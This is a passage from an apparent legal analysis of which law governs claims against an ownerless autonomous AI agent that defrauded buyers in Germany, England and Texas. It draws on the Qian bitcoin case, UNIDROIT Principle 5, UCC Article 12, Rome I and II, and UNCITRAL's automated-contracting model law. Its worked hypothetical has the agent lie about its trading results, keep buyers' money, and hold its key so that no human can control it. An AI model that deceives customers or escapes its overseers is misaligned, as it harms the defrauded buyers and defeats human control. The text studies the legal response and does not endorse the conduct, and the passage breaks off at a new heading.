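| Switzerland | No members, and probably no organised assets; no state of organisation or administration | No recognition |
| Germany | No identifiable real seat, so probably German law | Not a partnership, which needs two partners, or a foundation, which needs official recognition |
| England | No place of incorporation | No foreign legal person to recognise, and English law does not create one |

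Riva includes customers' homes among the indicators of where the agent is administered, so the Swiss court could consider that half of the losses were in Germany. But this is only a clue to where the management is, since a company can sell to Germans without being run by them. Mäsch's approach has a better chance of leading to German law because it does not require the court to find a management. The agent would still have no legal personality, since German law has no category for it.

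None of this protects a hidden deployer, because no company shields that person from the buyers' claims. Recognising the agent as a company under its own code could hurt the buyers, because the releaser could then argue that only the agent owes them money. Recognition would help them mainly if nobody was behind the agent, because the agent would then be a debtor with $400,000.

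## Choosing the law for the assets the agent holds

The buyers may not need to find anyone who owes them money if they can show that some of the assets in the wallet still belong to them. Such a property claim usually ranks ahead of ordinary debts, and its value rises and falls with the price of the asset. If the price of ether tripled, the $220,000 of ether in the wallet would be worth $660,000, but buyers who were only owed money could collect no more than their $300,000 plus interest.

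Countries differ over whether fraud victims have such a claim, and English law is among the more generous. In *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a man took just over £20,000 that he held on trust for other people and used it to pay premiums on his life insurance. After he died, the House of Lords gave those people a proportionate share of the £1 million payout. In many other countries, they could have claimed only the money he took.

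### A fortune in seized bitcoin

In October 2026 an English court had to choose between two such laws with billions of pounds at stake. The Crown Prosecution Service describes the case in *How we prosecuted Europe’s biggest crypto money laundering case*. Zhimin Qian had run a Ponzi scheme in China, paying early investors with later investors' money, and more than 128,000 people lost about £600 million. When the Chinese authorities started investigating, Qian turned £20 million of the proceeds into bitcoin and fled to Britain. Her attempt to buy an expensive house in London alerted the police, who seized more than 61,000 bitcoins.

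British prosecutors want the state to confiscate the coins. Section 281 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 lets people object that such property belongs to them, and the High Court's March 2026 order in *Director of Public Prosecutions -v- Ms Zhimin Qian and another* lists thousands of applicants who have done so. They have to show that they own the coins, not just that Qian owes them money. Who owns the coins may depend on whether the court applies English or Chinese law.

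*U.K. Court Weighs Fate of 61,000 Bitcoins Seized in Massive Chinese Fraud* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reports that English law could let 16,000 victims claim property rights in the bitcoin. At the July hearing, the Director of Public Prosecutions argued for Chinese law. The victims' lead law firm made four overlapping arguments so that their claim would survive if the judge rejected any one of them. Receivers acting for Qian's company also claimed the coins, according to Caixin's *钱志敏比特币案关键进展* (2026).

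On 12 October the court ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' property claims. They may now recover at most their original investment and interest, according to Caixin's *独家｜英高院裁定钱志敏案比特币追索适用中国法 受害者或与巨额增值无缘* (2026). Qian paid an average of about 2,815 yuan per coin in 2014, and on the day of the ruling the price was about 560,000 yuan, roughly 200 times as much. According to Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim*, the coins are worth more than £5 billion and the ruling improves Britain's chances of keeping them. At Caixin's price they are worth about 35 billion yuan, or nearer £4 billion. On either figure, the increase in value is several times what the victims lost.

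Chinese law was the natural candidate because the investors and the company were in China, and Qian bought the coins through Huobi, then a Chinese exchange. England's main link with the coins was that Qian had fled there and the police had seized them there. If that were enough to change the governing law, a fraudster could alter her victims' rights by fleeing to another country.

The judge did not decide who owns the coins. A court in Tianjin has accepted a petition from Chinese prosecutors to confiscate the same bitcoin, and potential claimants have six months from mid-October to apply, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026).

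The buyers in the worked case were in England, Texas and Germany. Suppose they can reach only the $180,000 in stablecoins, and a court decides each buyer's claim under the law of the place where the agent cheated that buyer. English and Texas law sometimes treat a fraudster as holding the proceeds on trust for the victim. German law generally gives a defrauded customer only a personal claim to get the money back. If the English and Texan buyers could trace their payments into the stablecoins, they would take their $150,000 first. The German buyers would get the remaining $30,000, a third of what they would receive if all the buyers shared in proportion to their losses.

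### The law of the place where the thing is

Courts almost everywhere decide who owns a physical thing under the law of the place where it is. If the thing was sold or given away, they apply the law of the place where it was at the time of the transfer.

*Winkworth v Christie's*, an English case reported in 1980, shows how firmly courts apply this rule. Japanese carvings stolen in England from an Englishman named Winkworth ended up in Italy, where an Italian collector bought them in good faith. The collector later sent them to Christie's in London for auction. Despite these links to England, the judge held that Italian law decided whether the collector had become the owner, because the carvings were in Italy when he bought them.

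The rule has practical advantages. Buyer and seller can both see where the carvings are, and the authorities there can seize them. The same law also applies to everyone who claims them, wherever they live.

A token on a public blockchain has none of the features that make this work. Copies of the ledger are kept in many countries, so nothing moved from one country to another when one of the buyers sent ether to the agent. The private key has to be stored somewhere, but it can be in several places at once, and someone can copy it to another country without anything appearing on the ledger.

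English judges have often looked to where the owner lives instead. Mondaq's *Home advantage English courts confirm jurisdiction over crypto fraud claims* describes a recent example, *Smithers*. The judge wanted to avoid a technical debate about where cryptoassets are located, and concluded that the courts where the owner lives should have jurisdiction over tort claims about them.

This works better for choosing a court than for choosing the law of property. A judge deciding whether to hear a case can provisionally accept the claimant's assertion that she owns the tokens, but a judge deciding who owns them would have to know the owner before he could find the law that determines ownership. He could instead use the home of whoever owned the tokens before the disputed transfer, since nobody disputes that earlier ownership. In the worked case, this again gives a different law for each group of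 buyers.

### UNIDROIT Principle 5

UNIDROIT adopted its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law in May 2023. Principle 5 does away with location. EAPIL's *UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law Adopted* sets out the text, under which a court goes down a list and stops at the first rule that gives an answer:

1. The law that the digital asset itself expressly names.
2. Failing that, the law that the system recording the asset expressly names.
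3. Failing that, if the asset has an issuer, the law of the issuer's statutory seat, which is the official home stated in its founding documents. The public must be able to find out easily where that is.
4. Failing that, a fallback based on the court's own law. Each legislature picks one of two versions. Under Option A, the court applies the parts of its national law that the legislature has selected, and then those UNIDROIT Principles that the legislature has adopted. Under Option B, it goes straight to the adopted Principles. In both versions the country's ordinary private international law deals with whatever is left.

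Under the rest of Principle 5, anyone who acquires or transfers the asset is treated as having consented to the law that the first three rules select. That law applies to every asset of the same description, so two units of one stablecoin can't have different governing laws. If the issuer later names another law, the change does not affect existing property rights.

Principle 5 also provides that acquiring or disposing of a digital asset is "always a matter of law". A programmer therefore can't make whoever holds the private key the asset's owner merely by writing that into a smart contract.

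In the worked case, the ether and the stablecoins come out differently.

| Rule | Ether ($220,000) | Stablecoins ($180,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Law named in the asset | None | Possibly, if the issuer's published terms name one |
| Law named in the system | None, since Ethereum's rules name no law | None, if the tokens are on Ethereum |
| Issuer's statutory seat | No issuer today | The issuer's seat, if it publishes its name and seat |
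| Fallback | The court's own law or the UNIDROIT Principles | Needed only if the issuer is hidden or does not exist |

The ether result is slightly less certain than the table shows. A Swiss company sold the first ether to the public in 2014, in exchange for bitcoin. Principle 5 defines an issuer as a legal person that put the asset, or assets of the same description, into the stream of commerce for value and has publicly identified itself and its seat. A lawyer could argue that the company is therefore the issuer of all ether and that Swiss law governs it. A court would probably reject the argument, because the company has no part in creating new ether and few people who deal in ether today would think to look the company up.

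The stablecoin issuer's terms may contain a clause choosing, for example, New York law. Principle 5 lets a court take account of records associated with an asset if people dealing with it can readily consult them, so terms on the issuer's website could count. But the clause may have been meant only for disputes between the issuer and its own customers. HCCH records that when experts discussed a similar problem with electronic trade documents, one speaker distinguished between a choice of law in the document, which applies against everyone, and one in the system's rulebook, which concerns the system operator's liability. If the stablecoin clause is too narrow, the issuer's seat still determines the governing law, which may well be the law the clause chose.

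The same law would apply to all the buyers, whichever law that turns out to be. If it recognises a trust over the proceeds of fraud, the German, English and Texan buyers can all rely on that trust; otherwise, none of them can gain priority this way.

The reference to the recording "system" could also cause trouble because, as Charles Mooney told the experts while representing UNIDROIT at the Hague Conference, the Principles do not define the word precisely. Much crypto trading takes place on networks that run on top of Ethereum and periodically record their results on it. If one of these networks has an operator whose terms name a law, an agent that moves its tokens there may change which law a court would find applicable.

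EAPIL regrets how narrowly Principle 5 defines an issuer. A company that gives its tokens away has not sold them "for value", so its seat does not count. A company can also avoid the rule by not saying where its seat is. The definition also excludes any token that an ownerless agent issues, because such an agent is not a legal person.

Principle 5 covers ether. The Principles define a digital asset as an electronic record that is capable of being subject to control, and the private key to some ether gives its holder the powers that control requires. EAPIL's account also mentions cryptocurrencies as an example of the assets the Principles deal with. However, the Hague Conference's record of its November 2025 meeting reports UNIDROIT's representative as saying that Principle 5 "does not cover cryptocurrencies". The same sentence goes on to exclude assets that fail the test of controllability,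 so the record may misreport a narrower remark about those assets. The first three rules do not help with ether, because nobody has chosen a law for it and it has no current issuer.

UNIDROIT addresses its Principles to legislatures. Courts in London, Berlin or Texas do not have to follow Principle 5 unless their own lawmakers adopt it.

### The American and European fallbacks

American lawmakers have gone further and given every such asset a governing law. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that the states enact, and since 2022 it has included an Article 12 on "controllable electronic records", a category that includes bitcoin and ether. More than half of the states have adopted this article. Under section 12-107 a court goes through five steps:

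1. The asset, or a record attached to it, names a state or country as its jurisdiction for the purposes of the Code.
2. The rules of the system do so.
3. The asset, or a record attached to it, names a governing law in more general terms.
4. The rules of the system do so.
5. Otherwise, the law of the District of Columbia applies.

The last step is deliberately arbitrary. Under Section 12-107, the chosen law applies even if the transaction has no relation to the place. If the District had not enacted Article 12, or had altered it, the court would have to proceed as if the District had enacted the official text. The fallback therefore selects the official text of Article 12 more than the law of a place, much as Option B selects the UNIDROIT Principles.

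EAPIL notes that the start of Principle 5 closely resembles section 12-107. But if a stablecoin's terms don't specify a governing law, Principle 5 applies the law of the issuer's seat. Section 12-107 has no such rule, so an American court would apply District of Columbia law even if the issuer were in Singapore.

The District's law would not determine whether the agent's lie gives the buyers a claim to the ether. Section 12-107 covers only the matters in Article 12, which leaves that question to other law and mainly protects people who acquire an asset later. If the agent pays its Finnish host in ether, the host takes it free of any property claim, provided the host gave value, acted in good faith and had no notice of such a claim. The buyers therefore have another reason to write to the host early, because a letter asserting their claim would give it notice and remove this protection for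 later payments.

Germany's Electronic Securities Act of 2021 takes a more traditional approach. Under section 32, the law of the state that supervises the registrar governs property rights in an electronic security. If nobody supervises the registrar, the law of the registrar's seat applies, and if that seat can't be determined, the law of the issuer's seat. This is sensible for a company bond on a blockchain, because German law requires somebody to be responsible for the register. Ether is not such a security and has neither a registrar nor an issuer, so a German judge would have to fall back on the general rule that applies the law of the place where a thing is located, which the legislature wrote for physical objects.

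Liechtenstein reverses the usual order by determining first whether its law applies and then where the token is located. Its 2020 law on tokens applies if a Liechtenstein provider created or issued the token, or if the parties expressly choose it. The law then treats the token as located in Liechtenstein. This solves the location problem only for tokens that meet one of those conditions, and the buyers and the agent did not agree to Liechtenstein law.

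A German court and an American court could therefore apply different laws to the same ether, even if they agreed on every fact. Using District of Columbia law gives Americans certainty among themselves, but a German judge has no obvious reason to apply it to ether.

### Free choice and regulatory arbitrage

Principle 5 and section 12-107 let whoever writes a token's terms choose which property law applies to everyone who later deals with the token. French law shows why this is controversial. In 1969 the Cour de cassation held that French law alone governs property rights in movable goods located in France. It refused to let a German creditor rely in France on a security interest in a car, even though the interest was valid under German law. The parties' choice of law could not bind other people in France who had claims to the same car.

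On that view, free choice encourages regulatory arbitrage. An issuer can choose a law that favors it at its creditors' expense, and small states have a reason to offer one. The rule that anyone who deals with an asset consents to its law makes this worse, since most token buyers will never read the terms. According to HCCH, one of the Hague experts noted that EU doctrine is generally restrictive about free choice in property matters. Another question for the group was whether a chosen law should bind outsiders in every case or only on matters they could have foreseen.

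There are decent replies to these objections. The chosen law is the same for everyone and buyers can look it up beforehand, which is usually not true when the law depends on where a bitcoin is located. Principle 5 also covers only property issues, so naming a lenient state in a token's terms does not exempt the issuer from securities or consumer law elsewhere. It also allows bankruptcy rules to apply, such as those on undoing transfers meant to defraud creditors.

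The objection has more force when an agent issues a token, as the agents on Spore.fun do. Principle 5 does not require the person who named the law to be identifiable, or even to exist, so an agent could write a clause choosing the law least favourable to its victims, and a court following Principle 5 would start from that clause. If the agent named no law, the court would end up applying its own country's rules. The agent would therefore gain from naming one, even though it could not qualify as an issuer.

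The buyers needn't worry much about this, because the agent did not write the terms of any asset in its wallet. The same is probably true of most agents worth suing, because a token that an agent issued itself will often lose most of its value once the agent is known to be a fraud.

### The Hague Conference's project

Shortly before UNIDROIT adopted its Principles, it announced a joint project with the HCCH on digital assets and tokens. EAPIL hoped the project would deal with the weakest part of Principle 5, the final reference to each country's own private international law, which could lead to a different answer in every court. The joint project did not produce a rule. In March 2024 the HCCH's Council, the body of member states that decides what the HCCH works on, told the secretariat to study digital tokens in a separate HCCH project. The Council stressed that the results should not conflict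 with the UNIDROIT Principles, and UNIDROIT has taken part as an observer.

After an exploratory year, the participants unanimously recommended an experts' group, which the Council set up in March 2025. The group met in June and November that year, with about 55 people from 17 or 18 member states and eight observers at each meeting. Neil Cohen of Brooklyn Law School chairs it.

The experts chose Bitcoin and stablecoins as their main test cases. One expert described a real Bitcoin dispute in which the custodian's location determined whether anyone had property rights in a bitcoin. That makes custodians a promising link, but the group agreed that it must also deal with people who hold their own keys. For these people, the group considered two new connecting factors, the "last known user identified" and the "holder of the private key". According to HCCH, the experts agreed that the key holder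 could be relevant for Bitcoin, while Cohen thought the last identified user could be useful when no other link was available.

For stablecoins, they discussed using the location of the issuer, or of whoever controls the coins, instead of the asset's location. They also identified the disputes most likely to reach court, such as whether a transfer of stablecoins settled a debt and who is entitled to a coin's economic value. Another suggestion, borrowed from copyright, was to apply the law of the place where the claimant seeks protection. An author can have copyright in one country and not in another without much harm, but under this rule the buyers might own the same ether in England and not in Germany.

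Cohen insisted that connecting factors are of little use unless every country applies the same ones. If Germany applied the law of the key holder's home and England applied the law of the victim's home, a careful lawyer would still have to research both laws.

Since then, the group has moved away from asking which law governs a token. According to the HCCH, the group's focus shifted in 2026 towards the transactions and relationships that arise in "digitally mediated environments". Its topics now include custody, insolvency, creditors' claims, platform governance and cross-border remedies. The HCCH has assigned payment questions to separate proposed work on digital payments. That work would cover whether the buyers' stablecoins discharged a debt, while the experts' group would still deal with who owns the coins now.

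This change makes sense for most disputes, where the parties have some relationship with each other or with a platform. It is less helpful for an ownerless agent, because one side of every relationship may be missing. One expert had already suggested in June 2025 that courts were unlikely to deal mainly with fully decentralised arrangements any time soon, because regulators would be reluctant to license bodies they can't control, but the worked agent operates without having applied for a licence.

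In 2027 the Council will consider two recommendations from the experts. The first is to have a working group draft an instrument, preferably a binding one, on electronic versions of trade documents such as bills of lading. This work is well advanced and is based on the principle that replacing paper with an electronic record should not change the governing law. For everything else, including bitcoin, ether and stablecoins, the experts recommend only continuing their study under the new name. Even if the Council agrees, the buyers can't expect a treaty on who owns the wallet's ether for many years, if ever.

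### When a program holds the key

Many of the new laws rely on control, which they define as something a person has. Under UNIDROIT's Principle 6, a person controls an asset if they can obtain substantially all of its benefit, and if they alone can keep others from that benefit and transfer these powers. Section 12-105 of the US Uniform Commercial Code is very similar. Neither requires the person to be named, since they can identify themselves as the controller by using a cryptographic key. A deployer who hides but keeps the key therefore controls the wallet, although the buyers still don't know where the deployer is.

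Suppose that the agent generated its key inside a sealed processor and nobody can extract it. The hosts own the machines but cannot sign a transaction, so they don't have control. The agent can sign but is not a person. A court would be unlikely to treat it as one under the US Uniform Commercial Code. The Code defines "person" to include any "legal or commercial entity", and an agent selling a trading service is commercial, but the phrase comes at the end of a list of corporations, partnerships, trusts and similar bodies, all of which some law recognises as having rights and duties.

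The ether is still a digital asset even though nobody controls this holding, because the definition requires only that the record be capable of control. So the agent can't take its assets outside these laws by preventing anyone from controlling them.

Some of the consequences favour the buyers. Laws that protect innocent acquirers of tokens cover only a person who has obtained control, so the agent could not use these laws to defeat the buyers' claims, even if it had told no lies. But a host or supplier that the agent pays is a person and can have that protection, so the buyers' property claims will weaken as the agent spends.

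Connecting factors based on control are in more trouble. According to HCCH, the experts saw control as a possible link to "a human or juridical person", whose location is easier to identify than a token's. If there is no such person, a court could try the following substitutes:

- **The machine that stores the key.** This might lead to Finland or Singapore, but the agent may keep copies of the key on all its machines, including the one in an unknown place. It can also move the key within minutes, and neither country has anything to do with the fraud.
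- **The last identified user.** For money that the buyers paid in, this is the buyer who sent it, which gives German, English or Texas law. But Ethereum records a wallet's ether as a single balance, so nobody can point to the part that came from Munich. At least $100,000 of the wallet also came from somewhere other than the buyers' losses, and its last identified user could be an exchange or an earlier victim.
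- **The person who could change or stop the agent.** An investigator may find that the releaser kept a way to recover the key, as with the timed release built into tee_hee_he. That person would have a strong claim to be the one in control, and the wallet would have an ordinary defendant.

The last identified user is probably the best of these if nobody can recover the key. It gives weight to where people were when they parted with their money, which also mattered on the facts of the Qian case, and the agent cannot change it afterwards. But it divides a single pool of ether among several laws. That division is harder to justify for the stablecoins, because the law of the issuer's seat would apply to all of them. A judge dealing with the ether might reasonably give up on finding a single law.

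If all the buyers recover their losses in full, $100,000 worth of ether remains in the wallet, and it may belong to nobody. English law gives most ownerless property to the Crown. German law lets whoever takes possession of an ownerless movable thing keep it, though it is doubtful that ether is a "thing" for this purpose. Both rules apply only to property within the country. The agent can keep spending the $100,000 on rent until a court decides where the ether is or someone finds a way to move it.

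## Choosing the law for harm the agent causes and contracts it makes

Tracing the wallet's assets helps only buyers who can show that they still own something in it. The others need an ordinary claim, in tort for the agent's lie or in contract for the service they paid for. Without a deployer, choice-of-law rules tied to the victim mostly still work, while those tied to the wrongdoer or seller mostly fail. However, some rules that look tied to the victim also require a person on the other side.

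### Article 4 of Rome II

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use the Rome II Regulation (*Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2007) to decide which law governs a tort. English courts apply a British version with the same general rule. Either version can require a court to apply the law of any country, so a judge in London might have to apply Texas law.

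Article 4 starts with the place of damage, regardless of where the wrongdoer acted or where indirect consequences followed. This suits an ownerless agent because the court can ignore where the machines involved are located, even if one in Finland wrote the false results and another in Singapore collected the money.

The first of two exceptions applies the law of the country where both the victim and "the person claimed to be liable" had their habitual residence when the damage occurred. A court can't use this exception without knowing where the deployer lives. That matters little to the buyers, because a court that places each buyer's loss at the buyer's home would apply the same law anyway.

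The other exception applies if the tort is "manifestly more closely connected" with a different country, perhaps because the parties already had a contract. EAPIL's *Effectenbezitters* (2021) notes that courts must apply it restrictively. The judge would also struggle to identify that country in this case. Rented machines in Finland are a weak reason to choose Finnish law because they could move next week.

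The law that Article 4 selects also determines who can be liable. If that is German law, a program can't owe damages. Rome II therefore determines which law governs the German buyers' claim, but it doesn't identify a defendant.

### Where a wallet loses money

The difficulty that *Kronhofer* raised for jurisdiction also applies to the place-of-damage rule here. A financial loss may not count as occurring in the victim's home country just because the victim is poorer there.

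The European Commission's *The application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025), its first general review of Rome II, finds no clear line in the case law. In *Kolassa* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) placed an investor's loss at his home, where the bank that managed his account was also located. In *VEB v BP* (2021), it refused to rely on the location of investors' accounts because BP had no statutory reporting duties in the country where they were held. Both cases concerned jurisdiction, and both involved an account kept by a bank or investment firm, which a buyer who holds her own private key does not have.

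The more recent case *Wunner* (2026) is closer to the buyers' situation. EAPIL's *CJEU* (2026) describes how an Austrian lost nearly €20,000 at an online casino run by a Maltese company that had no Austrian gambling licence and later went bankrupt. The player sued two of the company's former directors, and the court held that the damage occurred where the player habitually lived.

According to the CJEU's press release *Online games of chance* (2026), the court reasoned that Austria's ban on unlicensed gambling protected the player's interests and that the player had taken part from Austria. The court also treated online games as happening where the player lives, because they are hard to place anywhere physical. Paying through an account at a Maltese bank did not move the damage to Malta. The court's Advocate General had also rejected the argument that the case was manifestly closer to Malta,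 according to Mondaq's *The Digital Dice Roll*.

It is uncertain how far this helps victims of ordinary fraud. EAPIL reads the judgment as defining the harm as the violation of the gambling ban, not the lost money. Cassar Pullicino and Refalo (2026) object in *The Titanium Brace Tightens* that the court applied a rule for consumer contracts to a tort claim. Geert van Calster, commenting on EAPIL's post, thinks the court has effectively given up on locating internet torts and that too much now depends on how claimants word their claims.

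Many financial services need a licence in Germany. If the agent's trading service was one of them, Van Calster's complaint suggests that the German buyers should plead that someone sold it to them illegally. That claim would be much closer to *Wunner* than a plain allegation of lying.

The judgment also weakens the protection a hidden deployer might get from forming a company. Rome II excludes directors' liability for a company's debts, leaving it to company law, but the court held that this exclusion does not cover duties a director owes to the public. Cassar Pullicino and Refalo find the distinction artificial because deciding to sell without a licence is a typical management decision. Under the ruling, the people behind a foreign company can be liable to victims under the law of the victims' own country.

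Lawyers have proposed several ways to place a purely financial loss:

- **The victim's home**, as in *Wunner*. The victim can prove it and the agent can't change it.
- **The account the money came from.** This works for a buyer who paid from a bank or an exchange, but not for one who used her own wallet.
- **The affected market.** The Commission reports that most scholars prefer this for misleading statements about securities, because all investors then have the same law. A service sold through a smart contract is not listed on any market.
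- **A single law chosen through the closer-connection exception.** Again, the judge needs a country to which the whole fraud belongs.

For ownerless agents, the victim's home is clearly the best of these, but it means one fraud can fall under many laws. The Commission confirms that courts must locate the damage separately for each victim, even in a collective action. It also reports a suggestion from EU governments that courts could divide such actions into batches by governing law. The buyers' claims would need three batches, but claims from victims in forty countries might need forty.

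A special rule for AI would not necessarily solve this. The European Parliament once proposed one for fault-based claims over low-risk AI systems. It would have applied the law of the member state where the harm occurred, which would have left the same uncertainty about money. *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) called the overall scheme a regrettable step backwards. In its 2025 review, the Commission concluded that it may be too early for AI-specific rules because courts had little experience with such cases.

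### Product liability under Article 5

Article 5 of Rome II covers damage caused by a product. It would matter most if an agent destroyed property or data and the victim sued the company that trained the model. The court considers the country where the victim lives, then the country where someone acquired the product, then the country where the damage occurred, and applies the law of the first one in which the product was on the market.

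It is easy to establish where the victim lives, but harder to establish where the product was marketed. A company that offers open weights for download worldwide has arguably marketed them everywhere. An agent that finds its own customers, and that nobody advertises, may not be marketed anywhere in the usual sense. Rome II has no rule for choosing the law when the product was marketed in none of the three countries.

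The law of the defendant's home country applies instead if the defendant could not reasonably foresee that the product, or one of the same type, would be on sale in the country whose law would otherwise apply. Only a known developer could raise this defence, because an unknown releaser won't be in court. The defence would not be very convincing if the developer had put its model on a public website.

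Article 5 probably does not help the buyers. They complain that they were lied to, not that a product was defective, and the EU's Product Liability Directive would not cover their loss anyway.

### The American test

Many American states, including Texas, apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the issue. The test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* (1971), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. For torts in general, the court weighs where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centred.

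Section 148 has a more detailed version for fraud. If the defendant made the false statements in the same state in which the victim received and relied on them, that state's law usually applies. Nobody knows where the agent's statements came from, so a court would turn to a list of six factors:

| Factor | The Texan buyers |
|---|---|
| Where the victim relied on the statements | Texas |
| Where the victim received them | Texas |
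| Where the defendant made them | Unknown |
| Where the parties live or do business | Texas for the buyers, unknown for the seller |
| Where any physical thing involved in the deal was | There was none |
| Where the victim had to perform the contract | Texas, if that means where they paid from |

According to the official commentary, if two of these factors, other than the defendant's home, are in one state, that state's law will usually apply. This test works better than Rome II for an ownerless agent because a missing fact carries no weight and the judge need not decide where a buyer's money is when the buyer loses it. The result would be less predictable, however, if a Texan had read the agent's claims in Austin and paid from a hotel in Tokyo.

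### Contracts under Rome I

Article 4 of Rome I, officially *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), applies the law of the provider's home to a service contract with no chosen law. For types of contract that the regulation does not list, the court applies the law of the home of the party that gives the "characteristic performance". This is normally the party that delivers something in return for money, because a duty to pay is much the same in every contract.

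Nobody knows where the agent's provider resides, or whether there is one. The location of the machines running the agent is a poor substitute. A business resides at its central administration or, if one person runs it, at that person's principal place of business. Under EU e-commerce law, a company likewise isn't established in a country merely because the technology behind its website is there.

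If the law "cannot be determined" in these ways, the court applies the law of the country most closely connected with the contract under Article 4(4). This fallback is mainly for deals such as swaps, in which neither side's performance is the characteristic one. An unknown address is a different problem, since the provider may well have a home that nobody in court can identify, but the wording seems wide enough to cover it. The judge would then weigh facts such as where the buyer lives, where the buyer used the service, and the website's language. Most of these point to the buyer's home country, which would normally carry little weight under Rome I.

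Article 6 of Rome I has a separate rule for consumer contracts, which applies the law of the consumer's home country if the seller does business there or directs its business there. The rule also depends on who the seller is, because Rome I defines a consumer contract as one with "another person acting in the exercise of his trade or profession". A hidden deployer who sells trading services for profit fits that description even if nobody can identify them, but an agent with no deployer does not fit it because the agent is not a person.

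A sympathetic judge might stretch the wording, since consumers need no less protection when the seller is more automated. It may also be hard to show that the seller directed its business to Germany. An agent's reply in German to a customer who wrote in German is much weaker evidence of this than a German-language website, because the agent would have answered a Finnish message in Finnish.

### Whether there is a contract

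A contract needs at least two parties, and it is doubtful that the buyers contracted with anyone. Under Article 10 of Rome I, the law that would govern the contract if it were valid determines whether the contract exists. To identify that law, a judge may have to assume that there is a seller and guess where the seller lives, before finding out whether the law recognises one.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, addressed part of this problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 then attributes the system's actions to people:

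1. Between the parties to a contract, any procedure they have agreed on applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. A surprising outcome is not by itself a reason to refuse attribution.

The guide explains that an automated system is a tool with no will or legal personality. Courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and the practices of the trade. That person need not have known about the particular transaction. Attributing the action to someone does not settle liability, which the Model Law leaves to other rules.

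When a deployer is hidden, it is easy to conclude that the buyers have a contract with a real though unnamed person, because the deployer started the agent, may still control it and probably benefits from its sales. The case is harder when the deployer has lost control, but launching the agent to sell things still links them strongly to its contracts, particularly if they still receive the proceeds.

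The Model Law has no answer if nobody used the system. Suppose one agent launched another, which then decided to sell trading services and kept the money. The first agent's deployer may have a stronger link to the second agent than any other person does, and still not have used it "for that purpose". Under Article 3, courts are to fill gaps using the Model Law's general principles. One judge might start from the principle that systems are only tools, infer that some person must answer for every sale, and attribute the sale to the original deployer. Another might conclude that a sale with no person behind it is not a contract. Article 5 would not prevent the second conclusion, because the objection is that a party is missing, not that no human reviewed the sale.

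The American statutes on electronic contracts leave a similar gap. The main ones are the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has enacted, and the federal E-SIGN Act, which requires that the software's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm briefing, points out that the drafters had predictable software in mind and reports no known case in which a court has squarely applied either statute to a semi-autonomous AI agent. It warns businesses not to assume that an identifiable human stands behind every agent they deal with.

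### Lies before the sale and claims for repayment

The agent misstated its results before the buyers paid. For a claim based on that misstatement, Article 12 of Rome II, which covers wrongs in the dealings that lead up to a contract, probably displaces Article 4. The court applies the law that governs the contract, or would have governed it if the parties had made one. If the court can't determine that law, it can apply the law of the place of damage. The drafters thus provided a rule tied to the victim for cases in which a rule tied to the seller fails.

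A claim for repayment is harder to bring. German courts hearing gambling cases have often treated the contract as void and ordered the money returned. Conflict of Laws' *Trending Topics in German PIL 2024* notes that this spares them from having to decide where a financial loss occurred. The approach works against a casino company, but an agent with no deployer has no obvious location. When no contract or other relationship determines the law and the parties do not habitually live in the same country, Article 10 of Rome II applies the law of the country where the enrichment took place, and it is unclear which country that is for money in the agent's wallet. The claim also requires someone who received the money, and if the agent has no deployer, no person has been enriched.

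| Rule | Fact it needs | Does an ownerless agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome II, Article 4: place of damage | Where the victim suffered the loss | Yes, with doubts about purely financial loss |
| Rome II, Article 4: shared residence | The defendant's home | No |
| Rome II, Article 4: closer connection | Another country with much stronger links | Rarely |
| Rome II, Article 5: products | The victim's home and where the product was on sale | The first, and sometimes the second |
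| Rome II, Article 10: repayment | Where the recipient was enriched | No |
| Rome II, Article 12: dealings before a contract | The contract's law, or else the place of damage | Usually the second |
| US test for fraud | A balance of facts about both sides | Enough of them |
| Rome I, Article 4: services | The provider's home | No |
| Rome I, Article 4(4): closest connection | The country with the strongest links | Weakly, through the buyer |
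| Rome I, Article 6: consumers | The consumer's home and a professional seller who targeted it | Only if a person is behind the agent |

### The law for each group of buyers

We assume that each group gets its case before a court at home, and that the buyers were at home when they read the agent's claims and paid.

| Buyers | Tort | Contract, if a hidden person runs the agent | Contract, if nobody does |
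|---|---|---|---|
| German, $150,000 | German law | German law for consumers the seller targeted; probably German law for the rest | Probably none |
| English, $100,000 | English law | English law for consumers the seller targeted; probably English law for the rest | Probably none |
| Texan, $50,000 | Texas law | Probably Texas law | Probably none |

The tort column is more reliable. *Wunner* does not bind English judges, because the court decided it after Britain left the EU, but if a buyer read the lie in England and paid from there, there are few other places where the loss could have occurred. In Texas, a court following the *Restatement* would normally apply the law of the place where the contract requires most of the service to be performed. Nobody knows where that is, so the law governing the Texan buyers' contract claim would depend on the general balance of connections.

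If the Texans found a way to sue in London, the court would probably still apply Texas law to their tort claim, because Rome II treats Texas as a separate country for this purpose. But they might receive less than a Texas jury could award, because an English judge may refuse to award excessive punitive damages.

These results could change if someone identifies the releaser. If she runs her business from Lisbon, the German and English courts would apply Portuguese law to the contracts of buyers who bought for business purposes and, under Article 12, probably to their claims over the lie. Consumers whose countries she targeted would keep their own law. The Texans would probably keep theirs too, because her location is unlikely to outweigh the other facts. The business buyers in Germany and England should therefore also plead a claim that does not depend on the sale's terms or the talks before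 it, such as one for selling a financial service without a licence.

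## What a court can do when no single country's law fits

The usual rules are most likely to fail for the $220,000 of ether in the agent's wallet. The ether has no issuer, no custodian and no single location, and there may be no person who holds its private key. A judge deciding who owns it could apply her own country's law, develop special rules for such cases, or treat the blockchain's code as law. The parties could also go to arbitration instead.

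### The court's own law

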